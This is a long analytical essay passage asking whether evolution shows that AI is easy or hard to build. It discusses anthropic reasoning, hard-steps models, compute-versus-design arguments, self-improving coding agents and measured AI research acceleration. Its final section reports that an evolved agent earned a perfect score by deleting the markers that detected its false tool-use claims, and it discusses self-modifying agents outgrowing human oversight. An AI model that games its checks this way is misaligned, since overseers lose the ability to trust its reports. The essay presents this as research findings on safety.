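It is not evidence that engineers could have reproduced evolution's achievement from nothing with 10²⁷ operations, because Astra learned from human writing. About 10¹¹ people have ever lived. If each brain ran for 10⁹ seconds (about 30 years) at 10¹⁵ operations per second, together they performed 10³⁵ operations, about a hundred million times as many as Astra's training. Only a little of that thinking went into text, and serious estimates of the brain's speed range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Even so,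 Astra learned from the results of a search far larger than its own training, carried out by brains that evolution had produced. People also designed the training method, which relies on gradients that natural selection doesn't have.

Cotra's forecast went wrong for a different reason. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks back at its headline date, in the 2050s, which now seems much too late. Cotra expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. The evolution anchor had little effect on that date, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out. But the mistake about algorithms matters for any estimate of this kind, because the computation a task needs depends on the method.

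### Every observer's planet produced intelligence

Both versions of the evolutionary argument assume that intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce. Shulman and Bostrom explain why we can't infer this from the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth. Suppose that it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the planets that have life. If the universe is large enough, it still evolves somewhere, and only the beings on those planets can ask how hard it was. They all find that intelligence evolved on their planet, just as they would if it evolved on most planets. This is an observation selection effect, in which the evidence is filtered by the requirement that someone exist to observe it.

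Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and the two leading rules give different answers. Imagine someone tosses a fair coin, then creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. Each person wakes alone in a numbered room. You wake up, learn all this, and find that your room is one of the first ten.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of your group of observers. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. Once you see that you are in one of the first ten rooms, heads is much more likely, because everyone is in those rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% are if it landed tails. The probability of heads is 1/(1 + 0.01) = 100/101. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for possibilities with more observers. Tails therefore starts out 100 times as likely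 as heads, and seeing your room number makes the two equally likely again.

The objection almost disappears if you accept the self-indication assumption. If intelligence evolves easily, there are vastly more observers like us, so the assumption favours easy evolution by a factor of up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰. But we arrived late in our planet's history and see no aliens, and such observers would be rarer if intelligence always appeared quickly and spread through the galaxy. The assumption therefore doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution.

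Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that this rule has strange consequences. Someone whose biological evidence favours extreme hardness by a trillion trillion to one should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is false. The rule also makes you certain that there are infinitely many observers like you, provided you gave the idea any chance to begin with. I would put little weight on the rule here, because almost nothing in biology can change the answer it gives, which makes it a poor way to learn from biology.

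Under the self-sampling assumption, the fact that we evolved is no evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, if the group of observers includes only intelligent beings. Other facts about life on Earth can still be evidence if they are facts that observers would not necessarily observe.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Intelligent observers will always find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but they won't necessarily find it in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks, and one captive crow bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.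 Elephants split from our line about 100 million years ago and rival the great apes on some tests.

If evolution reached these abilities several times from such a simple start, then getting from early nervous systems to a crow's brain was probably not the part that needed extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom set out how much this leaves open:

- All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, so the evidence can't show how hard neurons were to evolve. The ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made later brains possible. Eyes evolved separately in many lines, but they all use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had.
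- A crow's brain may work in a way that doesn't scale up, just as a chess program can beat people at chess without being a step towards general intelligence.
- No other living species has reached human level. This is weaker evidence of difficulty than it looks, because the first species to get there takes over the role of tool-user and may wipe out its rivals, as humans may have done to other hominids.

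### What the timing can and can't show

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter used the timing of our arrival to argue the opposite, that intelligence rarely evolves. Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, and the planet will stay habitable for only about another billion. Carter saw no reason for the typical time intelligence takes to evolve to be close to the lifetime of a star, so it is probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we would expect to have appeared early. We appeared late, so it is probably much longer, which would mean that most planets like Earth never produce intelligence.

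Carter's model also limits how many hard steps there were. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) defines a hard step as one that is essential to the outcome and improbable in the time available. If the steps have to happen in order, the chance of finishing n of them by time t is proportional to tⁿ. Earth finished about 80% of the way through its habitable period. Among planets that finish all n steps while still habitable, the share that finish at least that early is therefore 0.8ⁿ.

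| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion |

According to Carter's later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), n hard steps finish on average n/(n + 1) of the way through the habitable period, which is 80% for four steps. Shulman and Bostrom take the timing to suggest fewer than eight hard steps, although eight would still finish this early 17% of the time. The timing effectively rules out hundreds of hard steps, as well as the idea that luck sped up the whole history of intelligence a little at a time.

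We can't tell from the timing of Earth's history whether a step had odds of one in a hundred or one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The economist Robin Hanson compared the steps to locks that someone has to pick by trial and error within an hour. Suppose one lock takes ten hours on average and another takes a million years. In the rare cases where someone opens every lock in time, these two take about the same fraction of an hour. Earth's history is like a record of one such case. A single step with odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would be enough to make intelligence extremely rare.

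But the model does give evidence about where such a step could be. Hard steps tend to be spread over the whole period. If there were seven and the last one produced humans, the chance that another also fell within the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is under 1%. Together with the evidence from crows and octopuses, this makes it unlikely that evolution needed a long series of lucky events after nervous systems appeared.

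However, *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model* proposes that there may have been no hard steps. Complex life may have appeared late because the Earth's surface took billions of years to become suitable for it, for example by accumulating oxygen. Steps that seem to have happened only once may have happened several times, with only one line surviving. If so, Carter's coincidence has a geological explanation and isn't evidence that intelligence is rare. Timing also can't show whether evolution usually reaches a dead end. If most planets quickly evolve a kind of nervous system that can't scale up, and it occupies every niche, then few planets produce intelligence, but the dates on those that do are not unusual.

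The implications for engineers also depend on which steps in the evolution of intelligence were hard. Candidates include the origin of life and the first complex cells. If those were the hard steps, intelligence could be extremely rare in the universe without being especially hard to build, because a programmer starts with a working computer and needs neither. Only a hard step in the evolution of the brain itself would suggest that intelligence is hard to engineer. The evidence from other animals and from timing makes such a step less likely from the first nervous systems onwards, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the evolution of neurons was itself improbable.

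## Does the evidence favour producing AI by search rather than by design?

People who want to build intelligent machines can try to work out what intelligence requires and engineer it, or they can use a great deal of computation to search for it. Richard Sutton, Jeff Clune and Daniel Kokotajlo have each argued that searching with a lot of computation is more powerful than many researchers assume, though not all of them mean evolutionary search.

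### Sutton's bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that use a lot of computation end up far ahead of methods that rely on human knowledge. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. The argument has roughly four steps:

1. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper.
2. Most researchers work as if the amount available to them were fixed, and on that assumption building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system.
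3. Built-in knowledge helps for about as long as a typical research project, then the gains level off. General methods keep improving as computation grows.
4. So general methods win in the long run.

Chess is one of Sutton's examples. The machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game. They said that brute force may have won this time but was not a general strategy.

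Sutton's general methods include learning as well as search, so his argument doesn't favour evolution in particular. A general method can still waste most of its computation. Backpropagation and evolution strategies both work without built-in knowledge of chess or language, but backpropagation uses computation far more efficiently when a network has to learn from scratch.

Some of the evidence on neural architectures and LLM-driven search seems to count against Sutton's argument, because improving the search space, which people set, often helped more than improving the search method. But those comparisons used fixed budgets, some as small as $20, and Sutton expects human knowledge to help in the short run. Sorting networks are harder to reconcile with his argument. Human merging recipes hold or share the records for the largest networks, because the number of possible networks grows much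 faster than the speed of computers. More computation helps a search when the problem stays the same size, but a structure that people understand may stay ahead if the problem grows too.

In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, a repost of the essay, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) accepts that computation plus general methods keeps winning, but asks for what range of problems this holds. Chess suggests part of the answer, because a program can play millions of games against itself and the rules determine who won. Nobody has such an easy and complete test of whether a machine gives sound medical advice.

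### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, applies a similar argument to AI research itself. In what Clune calls the "manual AI approach", researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and then have to fit them together. The alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, which learns by itself how to produce general AI. It would need to automate three things that people now do by hand:

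- designing the architecture of the network
- designing the rule by which the network learns
- creating the environments or tasks from which it learns.

Clune's main premise is that learned solutions have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones in machine learning. He adds that evolution, a simple algorithm, has already produced general intelligence once. He concludes only that either search or design could produce general AI first, and that both are worth pursuing.

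Progress on the three parts has been uneven. Architecture search has produced useful designs, but most published language models still use architectures that people chose. For learning rules, Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google evolved an optimiser called Lion in 2023. It needs less memory than Adam, but later large models have mostly used Adam or Muon, both designed by people. Environments may be the hardest part. They were the largest uncertainty in the estimates of how much computation evolution used, and a search can't select for an ability that its environment never requires.

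### A trillion times more computation

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, asks what people could have built with the ideas of 2020 and a trillion times more computation. (An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten.) In the essay's scenario, computers suddenly become a trillion times faster in 2016, and companies have five years to use them. A project that used 10²³ operations in reality could use 10³⁵ in the scenario.

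Two of the imagined projects are evolutionary: one evolves minds in a simulated world, and the other does engineering by brute force. Kokotajlo introduces the second with NASA's evolved antennas, which he describes as far more efficient than the contractor's antennas they replaced, although NASA actually flew one of each type on every satellite. In the story, engineers simulate each design in a million times more detail, and an evolutionary search tries 1,000 variations in each of 1,000 generations, which together use up the factor of a trillion.

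These projects support an argument about when advanced AI will arrive:

1. With a trillion times more computation, the ideas of 2020 would very probably have been enough to build AI that transforms the world.
2. If so, the amount of extra computation that such AI needs is probably somewhere between none and twelve orders of magnitude.
3. Computation is growing quickly, so there is a substantial chance of reaching the necessary amount soon.

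The main objection to the projects is that they list inputs, such as ten thousand or a hundred million tests, without showing what capabilities those inputs would produce. This is a good objection to the evolutionary projects, because nobody has measured how the intelligence of simulated creatures rises with the computation used to evolve them. Even for antennas, further searching can stop improving the design. Several methods for shaping a bent wire agreed to within a few hundredths of a decibel, so a trillion times more computation would probably not have improved the wire much.

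Another objection concerns the step from premise 1 to premise 2. Scenarios that use a trillion times more computation are evidence that a trillion times is enough, but not that a thousand times is. Kokotajlo's argument can still work, but only for someone who already thought smaller increases had a fair chance of being enough. Suppose someone thinks the requirement is equally likely to be any whole number of orders of magnitude from 1 to 20. If they become convinced that 12 (a trillion times) is enough, the probability they had given to 13 to 20 moves to the lower numbers, and the chance that 4 or fewer will do rises from 20% to 33%.

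Training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 9,400 times as many operations as the 10²³ in Kokotajlo's example, which is just under four of the twelve orders of magnitude between that figure and the 10³⁵ in the story. With better algorithms than those of 2020, that was enough to produce a model that does research-level mathematics, which fits Kokotajlo's view that AI might need much less than the full trillionfold increase. But Astra learned from human writing, so it is not evidence that evolving minds would work. The 10³⁵ operations are also only a millionth of Ajeya Cotra's estimate for repeating evolution.

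### From an antenna to a mind

The ST5 antenna suited an evolutionary search in ways that a mind does not.

| | ST5 antenna | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a candidate | a simulator predicts its performance quickly and accurately | the candidate usually has to learn before anyone can test it |
| Score | gain and reflected power, from a written specification | no agreed measure of everything people want |
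| Search space | 12 numbers for an unbranched arm | billions of weights, plus the architecture, data and training method |

The size of the search space matters most for brute force. If each of the antenna's 12 numbers could take ten values, there would be 10¹² possible antennas. An exhaustive search with a trillion times more computation could handle only 12 more numbers. Evolution needs far fewer tests than exhaustive search because it builds on partial successes, and gradient descent needs fewer still. How much intelligence extra computation can produce therefore depends heavily on the search method.

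The antenna does support the narrower claim that, with a trustworthy simulator and a clear score, a search can use modest computing to find a good design that no engineer would have drawn. Parts of AI development meet those conditions. A program for a chip can be tested for correct output and timed, which helps to explain why AlphaEvolve could save computation in training Google's models, though speeding up training doesn't determine what a model should learn.

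### How companies make AI now

People choose the architecture of a leading language model, or at least the family it belongs to. They also choose the training text and the objective, which at first is to predict the next token. Gradient descent then sets the weights, and reinforcement learning later adjusts them. Throughout, developers test possible changes on smaller models and keep the ones that help. AI systems now write much of the code for these experiments and run a growing share of them.

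Whether this process counts as search depends on the definition. Gradient descent qualifies if search means any automatic procedure that improves a candidate by measuring how well it does, and it produces almost all of the finished model, since nobody sets the weights by hand. But most of the process doesn't qualify under a narrower definition that requires blind variation and selection. Reinforcement learning is somewhere between, because it generates varied answers and favours the better ones but uses gradients to change the weights. The developers' own experiments resemble evolution with well-informed mutations.

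So a company makes many choices between search and design, rather than one for the whole system. Every search in this process relies on someone's decisions about what may vary, how to score candidates and how to produce the next one. A company can choose how many of those decisions to hand over to a further search, and Clune's proposal would hand over nearly all of them.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

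In theory, a program could improve its own design. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change was beneficial. In practice, nobody can prove such things about a realistic AI system, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. (Clune is one of the senior authors.) Their system evolves coding agents. Each agent is a language model plus a program that gives it instructions and tools, and only the program evolves. A run has 80 rounds:

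1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. High scorers have a better chance, as do agents that have had few working children.
2. The parent reads the records of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes one improvement to itself.
3. It edits a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks, and 50 more if it can still edit code. The most promising agents get a longer test.
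5. The child joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The starting agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. The table shows how much the best evolved agents improved on it. SWE-bench consists of real problems in Python software, and Polyglot covers several programming languages.

| Test | Starting agent | Best evolved agent |
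|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, switched to o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

On Polyglot, the gain was 24 points on the tasks that guided the search and 16.5 points on the full set, so nearly a third of the apparent gain came from luck or from fitting those particular tasks. The rest seems real, since the agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score, and the improvements still helped with language models that the search had not used.

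The changes were ordinary. The agents learned to view part of a file, replace a single passage, make several attempts at a task and have a language model pick the best. On SWE-bench, the best agent did about as well as the best human-designed, open-source agent that the benchmark's team had checked, but worse than the leading private ones. One run took about two weeks and cost a lot in language model fees.

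Zhang and colleagues also tested whether self-modification mattered. When the original agent did all the editing, progress soon tapered off, which suggests that the improved agents were better than the original at making further improvements. The system also did worse without an archive, but in that test it always edited its latest working version, even if an earlier one was better. Refining the best version so far has matched systems with archives on programming problems, so the experiment doesn't show that the archive is necessary.

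The agents could not change the language model's weights, the rules for choosing parents or the tests. Zhang and colleagues assumed that agents better at programming tasks would be better at improving themselves. Some successors relax these limits. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by its descendants' performance, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes agents that share what they have learned. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents allows even the procedure for modifying the agent to be changed.

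### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The agents in these experiments improve programs built around a language model. AI companies also use AI to help develop the next model, and two assessments from autumn 2026 differ on how much this speeds up the work.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on test results, computing, staffing and the use of AI. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025. The table gives the ratio of the two rates, drawing on summaries in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the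 Teams Building AI* (2026).

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

Unreleased models make some difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7 times and that adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which helps to build better AI again.)

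METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration but thinks other factors were important in late 2025. On the main estimate, progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI would contribute about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. On the lower estimate of 1.4 times, AI would contribute about 0.3 of the extra 0.4, so the size of AI's effect is much less certain than its existence.

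METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR may have better reasons for its conclusion than it could publish, but outsiders can't check them. The published evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, and progress may be slower on work that is harder to score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that even the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

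By contrast, Google DeepMind's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, although AI has automated some parts of it. Decrypt reported that month that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that Google attributed the new model's above-trend score to more computation and investment.

In an interview published on 29 November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) cites figures from the October report showing that AI writes over 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still need repeated guidance or contributions from people.

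The report and the interview don't necessarily conflict. The report measured the overall pace of progress, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave an opinion, some weeks and several model releases later, about what contributed to it. AI could be doing a large part of the work while the pace stays the same, for example if progress would otherwise have slowed. The difference between the two companies may be real, or it may come from their different indexes and periods.

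Code is a poor measure of research speed in any case, for reasons given in the discussion of a personal analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR. Suppose a team spends half its time programming and the other half on work that AI doesn't speed up, such as deciding what to try. If AI makes the programming eight times as fast, a project takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.5625 of the original time, so the team works about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant programming would only double the team's original speed. When code takes less effort to write, teams can also test many more ideas without finding good ones much more often.

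None of these measurements separates search from design. An AI system that speeds up research might be testing thousands of variations, or fixing bugs and carrying out a person's plan. Participants in a July 2025 workshop that led to *When AI Builds AI*, by Georgetown University's technology and security research centre CSET, considered a similar disagreement. Some observers expect fully automated AI research, while others see AI's role as a mundane extension of existing software tools. METR's estimate weakens the second view in Anthropic's case, but it is evidence for automation, not for evolution in particular.

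### Scores, oversight and understanding

Zhang and colleagues warn that if the benchmark used to score a self-improving system doesn't cover everything people want from an agent, including safety, each generation can move further from what they intended. In one of their own experiments, they asked the system to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they had not used, and they detected false claims using special markers in the agents' records. One agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers. Its descendants could then inherit the trick, as happened with the incomplete transaction schedules.

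Zhang and colleagues also expect that repeated self-modification could make an agent's logic too complicated for people to understand and oversee. In their experiments, they ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and recorded every change so that a person could trace where a feature came from. For future systems, they suggest a part that the agent can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. Hyperagents, by contrast, makes more of the system modifiable. Zhang and colleagues also think a search could improve safety or transparency if people found a way to score them.

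CSET's report raises a similar concern, that rapid progress from automated AI research could impair people's ability to understand and control AI. Human design offers limited protection, because a network's weights are hard to understand whoever chose its architecture. But developers know what objective they trained the network on, which data they used and why they made each change. They would lose some of that knowledge if AI systems made those decisions and nobody had time to review them.

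The pace of research affects the time available for review. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on what it expected from future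 models.
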